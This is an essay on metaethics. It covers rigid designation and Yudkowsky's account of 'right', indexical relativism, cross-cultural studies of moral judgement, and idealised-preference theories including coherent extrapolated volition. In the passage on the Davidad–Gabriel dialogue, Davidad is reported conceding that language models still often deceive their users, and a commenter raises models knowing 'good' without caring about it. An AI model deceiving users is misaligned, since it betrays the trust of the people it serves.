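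The idea of making an account rigid is older than Yudkowsky's posts. David Lewis proposed in 1989 that something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. One objection is that petty sleaze would then have been a value if we had been disposed to value it. A possible reply, which David Wiggins had already suggested for accounts of this sort, is to "rigidify" the account by inserting the word "actual", so that values depend on how we are actually disposed. Petty sleaze would then not have been a value even if we had been disposed to value it, because our actual dispositions are against it.

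Lewis thought that this made the worry harder to express but didn't remove it. People in the other world could use "value" by the same rule as we do, and they would speak truly when they said that petty sleaze was a value. They are in the same position as the pill-takers. On Lewis's view, "actual" is an indexical that refers to the speaker's world, so an account rigidified in this way depends on the speaker's world much as "I" depends on the speaker. Peter Vallentyne, writing in the 1990s, also examined whether rigidifying could make an account of this kind objective. Rigidifying plainly makes moral truth independent of what people want in the situations we describe, but the reference of our word still depends on us.

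### Yudkowsky's resistance to the label

Yudkowsky does not describe his view as a theory of rigid designation. In a later essay on where morality fits into a world of physics and logic, he imagines three people who find a pie in unclaimed territory at the same moment. Zaire wants all of it. Yancy thinks that a third each is fair. Xannon thinks that a fair division would give equal weight to everyone's ideas about what is fair. Yudkowsky agrees with Yancy, and says that in a case this simple "fair" refers to a mathematical procedure that divides the pie into equal parts. The procedure gives the same result even if Zaire uses the word for something else. Xannon's proposal is circular because it defines fairness by people's ideas about what is fair, and those ideas must already be about something.

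Several philosophers had told Yudkowsky that this sounded like rigid designation. He disagreed, because he took them to mean that the word "fair" has a built-in power to refer to equal division. He said that someone who thinks of geometry on hearing the sound "numbers" believes nothing false and has only attached the sound to a different subject. He cares about fairness, whatever anyone calls it.

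Commenters replied that Yudkowsky had misunderstood the term "rigid designator". A rigid designator only has to keep its reference when we use it to describe other possible situations, and other people may use the same word for something else. By that definition, Yudkowsky's "fair" is rigid, because he applies the same procedure to every pie whatever the people around it believe. When Chappell explained how desires could fix the reference of a moral word without being what the word is about, Yudkowsky said this sounded good to him, but he wanted to know whether Chappell could say it without using the idea of reference, which Yudkowsky did not think was a basic feature of the world.

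Much of this dispute is about terminology, but Yudkowsky still needs an account of reference. He wants to talk about one logical procedure out of very many, so something has to determine which one he means. He suggests that axioms do this, or the rough mental images from which we could extract axioms. This works well for numbers, because people who count share the relevant images. But on this account, if Yancy and Xannon have different images of fairness, they are talking about different things.

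In the same essay, Yudkowsky argues that rightness must be logical, not physical, because we cannot imagine any physical change, such as changing a god or rewriting a stone tablet, that would make it right to slaughter babies. This doesn't follow, because the rigidity of a word can explain why no imagined change alters what it applies to, whether or not it refers to anything logical. Water is a physical substance, but if Kripke and Putnam are correct, we cannot coherently describe a world in which it is XYZ.

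### Dreier's indexical relativism

Some philosophers make the dependence on the speaker part of the meaning of moral words. James Dreier (2009), in *Relativism (and Expressivism) and the Problem of Disagreement*, defines indexical relativism as the view that moral expressions are indexicals. The context in which someone says "wrong" determines which property the word picks out. In the simplest version, the relevant part of the context is the speaker's "moral system", a technical term for something that specifies, for every possible world, which things each moral word applies to. In Kaplan's terms, "wrong" has a fixed character, a rule that maps the speaker's moral system to a property, but its content can vary with that system.

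Dreier imagines Alastair, a committed utilitarian who would remain one if he knew all the natural facts and his moral beliefs were consistent with one another. Alastair says that it is sometimes morally permissible to imprison a person we know to be innocent. By "permissible" he means that the act is among the options that produce the most happiness, an ordinary property that we could describe without moral words. Similarly, someone who says that it rained yesterday states a fact that he could also have stated by giving the date. Only his way of stating it is indexical. Dreier concludes that, on this view, there are no distinctively moral facts or properties.

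The main reason for holding indexical relativism is internalism, the claim that moral judgement is conceptually connected to motivation. In *Internalism and speaker relativism* (1990), Dreier argued that if accepting a moral judgement logically requires having a motivating reason, then a theory of what it is to accept a moral judgement must explain why. Indexical relativism explains this easily. If Mary's "wrong" refers to what Mary disapproves of, or would disapprove of under ideal conditions, it isn't surprising that she usually avoids what she calls wrong.

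If the machine that only wants paperclips used "right" for whatever its own system favoured, an indexical relativist like Dreier could say that it had our word and was applying it to paperclips. But Yudkowsky says that the machine isn't interested in what is right or justified at all. He invents a separate word, "clippyflurph", for what it looks for where a person would look for a justification.

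Ordinary usage counts against the indexical view. Suppose Jack points at a building and says "I live there", and Jill replies "So do I" while pointing at the Ritz. *Moral Subjectivism* (2003) notes that Jill has said she lives where Jack lives, because "so" picks up what Jack said and not merely his words. Now suppose Brian says "Murder is wrong" and a bigot replies "So is homosexuality". If "wrong" worked like "there", the bigot would have said that Brian disapproves of homosexuality, which is obviously not what he meant. The test is weaker if "wrong" works like other context-sensitive words, such as "local". If Jack is in Leeds and says by telephone that he is in a local pub, Jill can say "So am I" from a pub in York.

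Brogaard describes a man, John, who thinks that female infibulation is wrong, visits a country where people routinely practise it, and changes his mind. When Mary reminds him what he used to say, he answers that he was mistaken. On the indexical view, he could have said that he was right then too, because his standards were different. Someone who calls Michael Jordan tall and later says he isn't can explain, in a similar way, that he first meant tall for a man and then tall for a basketball player. Mary can also report that John now believes infibulation is not wrong, though she thinks it is. If she used "wrong" to refer to her own standards, she would be saying that John has a belief about her standards, and he has no such belief. Weatherson, in *Attitudes and Relativism*, also uses such reports to argue that moral words do not vary with context.

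These observations are strong evidence against the view that "wrong" has an indexical rule that competent speakers know, as they know the rule for "I". They are weaker evidence against Chappell's interpretation of Yudkowsky, on which people might speak slightly different moral languages without realising it. A British and an American speaker who had never noticed the two meanings of "billion" would have reported each other's beliefs and corrected their own past statements as if they meant the same thing by the word. But Chappell's interpretation implies that, if people's standards differ, a great many people have failed to notice that they are talking about different things.

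### Whether this is relativism under another name

Crossman called Yudkowsky a moral relativist because no neutral test could show that one person's standard is more correct than another's. Another commenter agreed, and said the position is usually called moral relativism or, more technically, moral anti-realism.

Yudkowsky replied that his account does not permit people to do whatever happens to be human. If someone asks why we should save a child, the answer is that children should live and be happy, which makes no reference to humans. Human brains respond to such considerations, and this explains why we save children, but it is not part of what makes saving them right. He said that if he thought it was, he would be a relativist and would have to accept that eating babies would be right if we wanted to eat them. Another commenter compared the human standard to the number 2. Aliens might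 change which standard humans follow, but they could not change the standard itself, just as they could not change the number.

This is a good reply to someone who holds the descriptive reading. Many relativists do not hold it, and one critic objected that these relativists could accept everything Yudkowsky had said. They say "the morality that humans in fact have" where he says "morality", and the difference is largely vocabulary. Another critic granted that "right" is rigid and that changing people would not change what is right. But he asked why Yudkowsky had chosen this standard over all the other possible ones, and he thought the only available answer was that Yudkowsky had looked at human brains and liked what he found.

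The charge is hard to assess because philosophers use "relativism" for different views. Dreier contrasts his own kind with what Max Kölbel calls genuine relativism. Suppose Kant says that it is wrong to punish an innocent person to prevent great public harm, and the utilitarian J. J. C. Smart utters the same sentence. An indexical relativist holds that they have said different things, while a genuine relativist holds that they have said the same thing, which is true relative to Kant's moral system and false relative to Smart's. Yudkowsky is not a genuine relativist, because he thinks a moral statement is simply true or false once we know which standard it concerns. But Dreier's indexical relativist thinks so too. For this reason, Brogaard calls "relativism" a misleading name for such views and says "contextualism" would be better.

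So Yudkowsky's reply shows that he is not one kind of relativist, but he could still be an indexical relativist. If each person's standard fixes what that person's "right" refers to, as his exchange with Ord suggests, and people's standards differ, then his account is relativist in the sense that concerned Crossman. It is not relativist, at least among human beings, if everyone's "right" refers to one human standard.

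### Who "we" are

Yudkowsky moves between "I", "we" and "humans" when he describes whose standard matters. If it is the speaker's alone, each person's moral words refer to what that person cares about, which connects them as closely as possible with motivation. But then what KillerRichard says is true. It also becomes harder for people to agree or disagree, since Yudkowsky himself says in *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* that this requires "a referent held in common".

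A wider "we" might include the people in the conversation. As Brogaard describes Gilbert Harman's view, someone who says that Jane ought to return a book is relying on motivating attitudes he shares with his intended audience, and on considerations such as Jane's promise to return it. The group therefore changes whenever he addresses a different audience. The group could instead be a whole culture, whose members rely on one another for the use of "right" as Putnam relied on others for "elm". A member with unusual desires could still use the word for the common standard, as a colour-blind man can call blood "red". But a reformer could not easily reject the common standard and speak truly, unless that standard already favoured her reform in a way most people had missed.

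Yudkowsky usually means the species. He told Ord that we share a moral frame of reference with the ancient Greeks but not with a machine that maximises paperclips. On this reading, one person who takes the pill and says that killing is right has said something false. But the connection with motivation is looser, since that person could learn that killing is wrong by the human standard and not care.

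The species is also a less natural boundary than it looks. Yudkowsky imagined aliens who eat their own children and have a word that translation software renders as "morality". He said the software was wrong, because morality is about saving babies and the aliens are talking about something else. A critic asked why we could not say the same about Spaniards, if they cared more about family duty and honour and less about freedom. Nobody thinks the Spanish word *ética* means "ethics-to-Spaniards". To treat the two cases differently, Yudkowsky has to show that Spaniards share our standard and the aliens do not, and the fact that Spaniards are human is not enough to show this.

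Lewis doubted that even complete agreement among human beings would be much comfort. We might all be disposed alike only because a famine had cut short some strange cultural evolution, or because a mutation of the brain had never spread. Yudkowsky can accept that we could easily have been different, since our word "right" would still refer to the standard we actually have. Differences among people now alive are a bigger problem for his view, because then there may be no single human standard for "right" to refer to.

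## How much moral cognition human beings share

If everyone's "right" refers to one human standard, people must share enough moral psychology for that standard to exist. They can still disagree about what is right, just as two children using the same method to do a long sum can get different answers because one forgets to carry a digit. Similarly, an Aztec who believed that human sacrifice sustained the gods might have reasoned much as we would if we believed it too. People can also agree while reasoning differently. Someone who adds and someone who multiplies will both get 4 from 2 and 2, and won't discover the difference until they try numbers such as 2 and 3.

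Yudkowsky's account requires people to share a procedure for making moral judgements, including how they get from the facts of a case to a judgement and how they revise it when they hear an argument. A survey of people's judgements is good evidence about this procedure only if it compares cases that differ in known ways, so that we can see which differences affect their judgements.

It is less clear how similar the procedures have to be. Suppose Ana and Ben both care about family and about fairness to strangers, but Ana puts family first when the two conflict and Ben puts fairness first. If no argument would change either one's ranking, they have different standards, even though they care about the same things.

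### The argument from evolution

Yudkowsky gives a biological reason to expect a shared procedure. In *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (2008), he argues that complex adaptations, which need many genes working together, must be nearly universal within a species. Suppose gene B is useful only to animals that also have gene A. While A is rare, B hardly ever helps, so natural selection does little to spread B until nearly every member of the species has A. If moral judgement depends on machinery that evolved this way, almost everyone should have that machinery.

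This leaves room for much variation. *The Psychological Diversity of Mankind*, a post on the same site, draws on a book by Gregory Cochran and Henry Harpending. They accept that humans have probably not had time to develop new complex adaptations in the last 50,000 years or so, but argue that minor ones can spread quickly and have powerful effects. A commenter on Yudkowsky's argument suggested that everyone may inherit the machinery for pity, for example, but people feel it in very different amounts, and some seem to feel none.

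The same mental capacities can also produce different results in different places. Nearly every child can learn a language, but whether a child grows up speaking Finnish or Tamil depends on the people around them. The evolutionary argument makes it likely that people have similar capacities for acquiring a moral standard, but Yudkowsky needs the standards themselves to be similar.

### A grammar of moral judgement

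John Mikhail, a legal philosopher, based his theory of universal moral grammar on Noam Chomsky's work in linguistics. English speakers can tell that a sentence is ungrammatical without being able to state the rule it breaks. Mikhail thinks people judge unfamiliar moral cases in much the same way, by unconsciously applying rules, and that some of these rules are innate.

Much of the evidence comes from trolley dilemmas. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one version, a bystander can turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In another, the only way to stop it is to push a large man off a footbridge into its path. Most people accept turning the trolley and reject pushing the man, though in both cases one person dies and five are saved. Mikhail's theory is that people work out the structure of the act, including who does what to whom and which effects are means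 and which are side effects. They then apply rules to that structure, such as one against intentional battery (deliberately striking or handling someone without consent). Pushing the man is battery, and it is the means of saving the five, whereas the death on the side track is a side effect.

This theory describes a procedure, which is what Yudkowsky needs, at least for cases of physical harm. *Early ethics* (2026), a study of preschool children, mentions that researchers have used the theory to evaluate 200,000 participants. But verdicts on these two dilemmas, however many, would not show which procedure people use. People might object to pushing the man because it uses him as a means, or because it involves touching him.

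A third dilemma helps separate these explanations. In the loop version, the side track curves back towards the five people, and the trolley will stop only if it hits the one person on the loop. His death is a means of saving the five, as on the footbridge, but nobody pushes him. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, collected 70,000 responses to the three dilemmas in ten languages. In every country, people found the ordinary side track most acceptable, the loop less so and the footbridge least acceptable. This suggests that both features matter to people everywhere.

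The countries differed in how readily people accepted a sacrifice. Acceptance was lower in Eastern countries than in Western ones, and lower where people have less freedom to leave old relationships and form new ones. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* (2025) notes that a study of 45 countries had broadly consistent results. It also objects that Awad and colleagues had no evidence for their suggestion that the common order comes from basic cognitive processes rather than cultural norms. If every society teaches its children not to shove people, people everywhere could have learned part of that order. The common order is therefore evidence that people respond to the same features, but not that the response is innate. The differences in acceptance suggest that people give those features different weights.

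Most participants in such studies live in large modern societies. *Small-scale utilitarianism* reports that a horticultural population in Nicaragua also showed high acceptance of sacrificing one person to save several, so such acceptance is not confined to industrial countries.

Several of the same researchers had earlier created the Moral Machine, a website that asked visitors whom a self-driving car should spare when its brakes failed. In 2018 they reported on about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Visitors generally preferred to spare humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. The preference for the young was much weaker in a cluster of mostly Asian countries. Because the site varied the characters at random, the results show which features influenced people's choices, but not how people reasoned. The sample was also limited to volunteers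 with internet access.

### Accidents and intentions

Many psychologists had assumed that people everywhere judge deliberate harm more harshly than accidental harm. *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions in moral judgment* (Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues, 2016) tested this with 322 people in ten societies. Eight were small-scale societies, including hunter-gatherers, herders and gardeners. The other two were Los Angeles and the rural Western community of Storozhnitsa.

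Each participant heard four short stories about someone who hit another person, poisoned a village well, took another person's bag or broke a food taboo. The researchers varied what participants learned about the person's reasons. For example, he steals the bag in one version and mistakes it for his own in another. Participants then rated how bad the act was, whether he deserved punishment and what others would think of him. Across all the societies, the odds of a judgement one point harsher on a five-point scale were 5 times as high when the person had an intention or motive to do the act. They were 20 times as high for theft, 7 times for poisoning and only 1.5 times for the food taboo.

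Societies varied widely around these averages. Intentions mattered most in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, and had no significant overall effect among the Himba of southern Africa or on the Fijian island of Yasawa. In those last two societies and among the Hadza of Tanzania, intentions made little or no difference to how people judged even some of the most harmful acts.

The researchers also asked about excuses for hitting someone. People in every society were more lenient toward a man who was defending himself or needed to reach a bucket to put out a fire. Insanity and honest mistakes made people much more lenient in Los Angeles but made no difference on Yasawa. People in no society were more lenient when the man sincerely believed that hitting a weak person to toughen him up was praiseworthy.

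This experiment is directly relevant to the procedure because the researchers varied what participants knew about a person's reasons while keeping the act the same. Barrett and colleagues conclude that reasons play some part in moral judgement in every society, but they reject the stronger claim that people everywhere consider reasons in most judgements of harm.

Yudkowsky could reply that the Yasawans have the same procedure as everyone else, but that a local norm discourages them from using part of it. Yasawa is in a region where people disapprove, in some contexts, of speculating about the reasons for others' behaviour. *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* (2021) describes a later experiment by McNamara and colleagues on the island. Indigenous Fijians there judged accidental harms more harshly than Fijians of Indian descent and North Americans did.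 But when the experimenters first drew participants' attention to thoughts, the islanders' judgements changed more than the other groups'. The islanders can evidently take a person's state of mind into account, even if they usually don't. However, the experiment did not test how they would respond to arguments, which is what Yudkowsky's account depends on.

Dan Sperber, a cognitive anthropologist, wrote in *How not to combine ethnography and experiments* that the work of Barrett's team had "many serious theoretical and methodological weaknesses". The small samples are one reason for caution. Each society had about 32 participants, so if the researchers divided the stories evenly, only about 16 people in each judged the deliberate or motivated version of the poisoning. The evidence that societies differ is stronger than the evidence about any one society's view of a particular crime.

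### Cooperation in the ethnographic record

Anthropologists' written records cover many more societies than these experiments. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, searched records of 60 societies for moral judgements about seven kinds of behaviour: helping kin, helping one's group, reciprocating, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources and respecting property. In 3,460 paragraphs they found 962 such judgements, of which 961 were positive. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where people admired open theft because it showed the thief was not intimidated.

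Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, used a computer to extend the search to 256 societies. They listed words associated with each behaviour and counted those words in 9,653 paragraphs. To check this method, they compared its results with the earlier human readings. For family values, it found 110 of the 138 paragraphs that the readers had marked, but also 469 that they had not. The table gives the percentage of societies in which each method detected each value.

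| Value | Human readers, 60 societies | Computer, same 60 societies | Computer, 196 other societies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping kin | 78 | 88 | 78 |
| Helping one's group | 73 | 95 | 88 |
| Reciprocity | 72 | 88 | 69 |
| Bravery (the computer also counted generosity) | 53 | 92 | 78 |
| Deference | 58 | 92 | 81 |
| Fairness in dividing resources | 15 | 58 | 43 |
| Respect for property | 90 | 85 | 76 |

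Alfano and colleagues assume that the computer's overestimates are similar in both sets of societies, so they infer that the values are about equally common in each. This is reasonable, but the new texts come from the same archive as the old ones, so the study is not a fully independent replication. Alfano and colleagues also found apparent counter-examples. One ethnographer wrote that the !Kung San of southern Africa attach no value to fighting and admire healers, and another wrote that Pashtun adults encourage children to steal. Alfano and colleagues interpret such cases as competition between values, in which, for instance, admiration for daring outweighs respect for property.

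Both studies are about verdicts. Curry and colleagues could not measure how strongly people held each value or how they resolved conflicts between them, though they had the impression that some societies put family before group and others did the reverse. Those societies could differ in the same way as Ana and Ben. People can also agree on a general value but seriously disagree about particular cases. An abolitionist and a slaveholder could both endorse respect for property, for example. Nearly every society respected property, but they varied in what people could own, and some allowed slavery.

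The theory behind the studies does not specify a procedure either. Alfano and colleagues say it does not depend on whether innate feelings, social norms or institutions lead people to value cooperation. The psychologist Paul Bloom made a similar complaint in a comment published with the 2019 article, and said he was unsure what evidence would refute the theory. He suggested that the wrongness of hitting someone without permission, which Mikhail thinks all humans respond to, might be closer to the core of morality than bravery or respect for possessions.

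### The psychopath

Even if most people share a procedure, some, such as psychopaths, may not. Psychopathy is a personality disorder marked mainly by callousness, shallow emotions and a lack of remorse, which people can have to varying degrees. The evidence about psychopaths' moral judgements is mixed. Maaike Cima and colleagues reported in 2010 that psychopathic offenders judged moral dilemmas much as other people did, and concluded that they know right from wrong but don't care. Michael Koenigs and colleagues reported in 2012 that psychopathic prisoners were more willing than other prisoners to approve of some harmful acts that would save more people. Even identical judgements would not prove that psychopaths use the same procedure, since they could have learned what other people condemn.

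In *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement*, Yudkowsky proposes a test that does not depend on verdicts. He says that a psychopath still shares our moral frame of reference if, fully informed, he would take a pill that made him stop being a psychopath. Yudkowsky says he would take such a pill himself if he learned that brain damage had impaired his ability to care about others. But he already cares about others, so his answer is little evidence of what a psychopath would do. A psychopath might refuse because he saw guilt as a handicap. He might also accept only because he wanted to stay out of prison, in which case he would pass the test without sharing our standard.

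Yudkowsky thinks it is extreme to say that we have nothing to argue about with another human being. His evolutionary argument allows for such cases, because nearly universal machinery can still fail to develop in some people. If a fully informed psychopath would refuse the pill, Yudkowsky could say either that the psychopath uses "right" to refer to something else, or that the psychopath uses it to refer to our standard but doesn't care about that standard.

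### Whether other minds would find the same standard

A standard shared by all humans could still be unique to humans. Curry and colleagues' theory gives some reason to doubt that it would be, because they derive their seven behaviours from game theory, the mathematics of situations where each party's results depend on what the others do. Other social animals could face the same problems and arrive at similar solutions. But as Bloom pointed out, many animals cooperate, including rats and dogs, which presumably have no notion of right.

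Two AI researchers, Davidad and Gabriel, debated a broader version of the question in *Dialogue* (2026). They asked whether good is a "natural abstraction", roughly a concept that very different kinds of capable learners would all tend to discover. Davidad thinks it is, and compares it to integration in mathematics, where he would expect aliens to have mostly the same methods as we do. He also thinks language models acquired the concept sometime between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5 and no longer merely mirror human values. He thinks this happened because the most efficient way to become good at strategy involves learning almost all human concepts and finding more coherent versions of them.

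Gabriel thinks nobody, human or machine, has discovered such an abstraction. If morality were like integration, he would expect a standard definition and agreed solutions to whole classes of moral problems. Instead, people still argue about abortion and prisons, and language models give contradictory answers depending on how a question is worded. Davidad replied that people could work out the area of a circle many centuries before anyone formally defined an integral. His example shows that discovery can take a long time, but it is not evidence that there is something to discover. The two also disagreed about how much moral weight an abortion has in the first weeks of pregnancy.

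Davidad relies heavily on his own long conversations with language models, and Gabriel objected that such conversations gradually change a person's judgement. Davidad accepted that models still often deceive their users. He blamed this on their training and on adversarial instructions, and compared the models to a student who understands calculus but still makes mistakes.

Language models are poor evidence for what other minds would discover on their own, because they learn from text that people wrote. One commenter suggested that human language records how groups learned to coordinate. If so, a model could learn our moral concepts from our writing even if a learner without that writing would never discover them. Yudkowsky can accept this, since his paperclip machine could understand our moral concepts too. Another commenter pointed out that language models might know what "good" means without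 caring about it.

If Davidad is right, good does not depend on human minds in the way Yudkowsky thinks. Davidad says the best human beings come closer to good than most people do, but he does not define good by reference to them. Better evidence would come from learners that had never encountered human moral writing but had to live alongside others with different aims. If they came to condemn slavery, that would support Davidad, but they might instead learn to cooperate among themselves and enslave anyone too weak to resist.

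## Idealised preferences as the source

People everywhere seem to notice many of the same features of an act, but they give those features different weights. Their present judgements may therefore not contain a single standard for "right" to refer to. But people who disagree today might agree if they knew more and had thought for longer, and even someone who never came to agree with anybody else could discover that she had been mistaken. Defenders of the idealised-preference account look past people's present attitudes to the attitudes they would have under better conditions. The account has this general form:

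*X is good (or right) if and only if a certain judge, in certain conditions, would have a certain attitude to X.*

A moral realist could agree that a careful and well-informed judge would oppose slavery, since such a judge might reliably notice that slavery is wrong whatever anyone thinks. Defenders of the idealised-preference account hold instead that slavery is wrong because the judge would oppose it, and they deny that the judge would be detecting something that was already there. *Moral Response-Dependence, Ideal Observers, and the Motive of Duty* (2004) groups such theories with those on which God's commands or preferences determine what is moral, because both explain morality by somebody's responses.

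### Filling in the formula

In 1952, Roderick Firth proposed an ideal observer as the judge of right and wrong. This observer knows every non-moral fact, can imagine all of them vividly, has no stake in the outcome and no special attachment to anyone, and is consistent, but is otherwise a normal human being. On his account, "Slavery is wrong" means that any such observer would disapprove of slavery. The observer considers the slaveholder's wishes only as facts about the situation.

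Richard Brandt instead looked at the desires of the person whose good is in question. In 1979 he proposed that we call something good if a person would rationally desire it. A desire is rational if it would survive the person repeatedly and vividly bringing the relevant information to mind. A man who has avoided dogs since one bit him in childhood might lose his aversion if he kept reminding himself, at the right moments, how few dogs bite. This process may leave cruel desires intact. If a slaveholder still wanted slaves afterwards, his desire would be rational. Brandt did not infer that slavery would then be right, because he explained wrongness separately, in terms of the moral code that informed people would support for their society.

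Peter Railton saw that what an informed person wants for himself may not suit his uninformed self. Someone who knows every street in a city doesn't want a map, though a visitor needs one. So Railton asks what a person's fully informed self would want his actual self to want. In one of his examples, a dehydrated traveller called Lonnie feels ill and longs for milk, which would make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want himself, if he were back in that position, to want clear fluids.

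Lewis, whose theory of value raised the question of rigidity, required the judge to have the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with the thing in question, which is a more specific requirement than full information. Someone may know that slaveholders separated families without ever having imagined what it was like to be the child. The attitude that matters to Lewis is valuing, which he defined as desiring to desire. If a smoker craves cigarettes but wishes he didn't, he desires them without valuing them.

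In the 1990s, Michael Smith proposed that an act is right in some circumstances only if all fully rational agents would want people to do it in those circumstances. Such agents have no false beliefs, all the relevant true ones, and a coherent set of desires. Smith's account therefore requires fully rational agents to converge on what they want, whatever desires they began with.

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky 2004) gives the most elaborate set of conditions. It proposes that a very powerful machine should aim at humankind's extrapolated volition, which is what people as a whole would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had spent longer growing up together. In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he believes that it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision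 is for box A and his volition is for box B. Yudkowsky did not offer extrapolated volition as a definition of "right", though Arbital's page later treated it as one.

A person's idealised preferences depend partly on the sort of person they wish to be. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve. Fred says he is doing it because Steve hurts people, but in fact he hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If the machine works out what Fred would want if he felt less hatred, it finds that he would be horrified by his plan, so it does not count Steve's death among the things Fred wants.

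Yudkowsky proposed combining everyone's volitions by weighing how strong and settled each preference is, rather than by majority vote. A strong and settled preference held by 10% of people might therefore outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60%. He also thought the machine should need more agreement to bring something about than to prevent it. In the same essay, he doubted whether such weighting rules belonged in the machine's starting design, because they could make it too hard for humanity to replace that design with a better one.

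| Account | Whose attitude counts? | Can different people get different answers? |
|---|---|---|
| Firth | Any ideal observer's | No. If ideal observers would disagree about an act, it is neither right nor wrong. |
| Brandt | The person's own, after vivid exposure to the facts | Yes, about what is good. |
| Railton | The person's informed self's, on behalf of the actual self | Yes, about what is good for each of them. He defines moral rightness separately, by counting everyone's interests equally. |
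| Lewis | "Ours", meaning the speaker's and those of people with similar dispositions | Yes, if the speakers belong to groups with different dispositions. |
| Smith | Every fully rational agent's | No. If such agents would not converge, nothing is right. |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | That of everyone now alive, extrapolated together | No. There is one result for everybody, and it may leave many questions open. |

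On Firth's and Smith's accounts, the abolitionist and the slaveholder can contradict each other because both are talking about the same idealised judges. Both accounts depend on a prediction that nobody has been able to test, that very different people would respond alike once they met the conditions for being such a judge. Brandt's account doesn't need this prediction, but it leaves more room for two people to seem to disagree when they are talking about different things.

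### Why idealise at all

The simplest reason for idealising is that people make mistakes. *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006), a blog post, objects to the crude relativist view that an act is wrong for you if you disapprove of it. On that view you are already as good a judge of morality as you could be, so you have nothing to gain from reflection. In one of Carlsmith's examples, Alfred wants his puppy to be happy and doesn't know that it is an unconscious robot. In another, Harriet feels a sadistic wish for a colleague to fail, and wishes that she didn't. If their present desires settled what was valuable for them, neither could be mistaken.

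In *Why idealize?*, Enoch (2005) argues that people who think attitudes are the source of value cannot justify idealising them by saying that it makes them more accurate. He compares desires to a watch. We keep the battery charged because a watch with a flat battery may show the wrong time. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be correct, and we would not have this reason to charge the battery. Similarly, a realist can improve a person's desires so that they better match what is already valuable, but a subjectivist thinks the desires themselves make things valuable, so it is unclear why he would improve them.

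The subjectivist could answer that idealised desires give more believable results. Enoch replies that many theories could match our verdicts, so a theory needs something else in its favour. Otherwise, subjectivists have just patched a theory based on actual desires because it gave bad results. Lewis had pointed out that we already idealise in ordinary life, since we try to imagine something more fully when we are unsure whether we would like it. Enoch thinks we do this because we assume, rightly or wrongly, that there is an independent fact to find out.

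He grants that a philosopher can avoid the objection by admitting that his theory revises our ordinary idea of value. The philosopher David Sobel considers this a large concession, and notes in *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) that Brandt, Lewis and Railton all presented their theories as revisions. But revision creates a problem when the question is what moral words refer to. If Brandt has given us a clearer concept to use from now on, he has not yet explained what made "Slavery is wrong" true when abolitionists said it in 1800.

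Sobel also gives a reason for idealising that does not depend on revision. Suppose testers want to find out which flavour of ice cream someone likes best. They have her clean her palate between samples, make sure she is equally hungry each time, and vary the order of the flavours. They can do this without any idea which flavour ought to win, because the fact they are trying to get right is what each flavour is like for her to eat.

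Sobel thinks information does the same for desires. A woman longs to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and that the marriage would be miserable. She wants the marriage she imagines, and in that sense she doesn't want the marriage she would get. If getting what we want is good for us, it is natural to count only desires for things as they really are. The subjectivist can therefore explain why information matters without assuming that any desire is correct. In his rejoinder, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, Enoch begins by observing that such theorists rarely let all our actual responses count.

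Sobel has a good answer where idealisation consists in learning what something is like, as it does in Lewis's imaginative acquaintance and much of what Brandt and Railton require. His answer does not cover Firth's impartiality, because a mother who puts her own child before another's may have a perfectly accurate picture of both. Nor does it explain why Smith's agents must be coherent or why Fred's hatred should shrink. Sobel says that his rationale supports an idealisation only to the extent that it promises an accurate forecast of the options.

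He was also defending an account of what is good for a person, and information may do less to settle what is right. A slaveholder might know exactly what slavery is like, both for himself and for the people he owns, and still want it to continue. To imply that slavery is wrong, the account needs either a judge other than the slaveholder or some condition besides information. Sobel's reply doesn't justify either.

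### Lives that no adviser could compare

It may also be impossible to give anyone a perfect forecast. Between 1988 and 1995, David Velleman, Connie Rosati, Don Loeb and Sobel all argued against the idea of a fully informed adviser on grounds like these. Sobel uses the example of a first kiss. To know what a first kiss with one person would be like, the adviser has to experience it as a first kiss. She then can't find out what a first kiss with somebody else would have been like, because that kiss would be her second.

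The same difficulty arises in comparing whole lives, as when a woman is choosing between staying in the village where she was born and becoming a war reporter. The village's contented inhabitants experience life there as they do partly because they have never known anything else. An adviser who remembers being shelled cannot experience it that way. We could wipe the adviser's memory before each life, but then she would have nothing to compare. If we restored all her memories at the end, she would recall the village as someone who had seen a war.

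Velleman pointed out that the same facts can move a person differently depending on how she represents them. A list of casualties and a film of one casualty might contain the same relevant fact, and a requirement of full information alone does not determine which she should use. Rosati doubted that an adviser who had changed enough to appreciate every life a person could lead would still have any authority over that person.

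A defender could replace the single adviser with a separate one for each pair of lives. But the advisers would have had different experiences, so they might rank the lives inconsistently. One who had lived as a villager and a reporter might prefer the village, one who had lived as a reporter and a nun might prefer reporting, and one who had lived as a nun and a villager might prefer the convent. Even if each adviser were fully informed about their own pair, the woman could not tell from their preferences which life was best.

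These objections are most damaging to accounts that need complete and accurate comparisons of everything a person could do. They matter less for simple choices, such as between clear fluids and milk. Sobel, who raised one of the objections, still regards informed-desire accounts of well-being as the most plausible.

Carlsmith thinks people underestimate how strange a fully informed adviser would be. He imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with tiny mirrored machines computing something no human could understand. Galaxy Joe says creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Ordinary Joe can't tell whether galaxy Joe has discovered something precious or gone mad. By hypothesis, he would agree with galaxy Joe if he went through the same process, but he can't conclude from this that the process is trustworthy.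 We would also hesitate to let a similarly enhanced version of a dog decide whether to put the original dog down.

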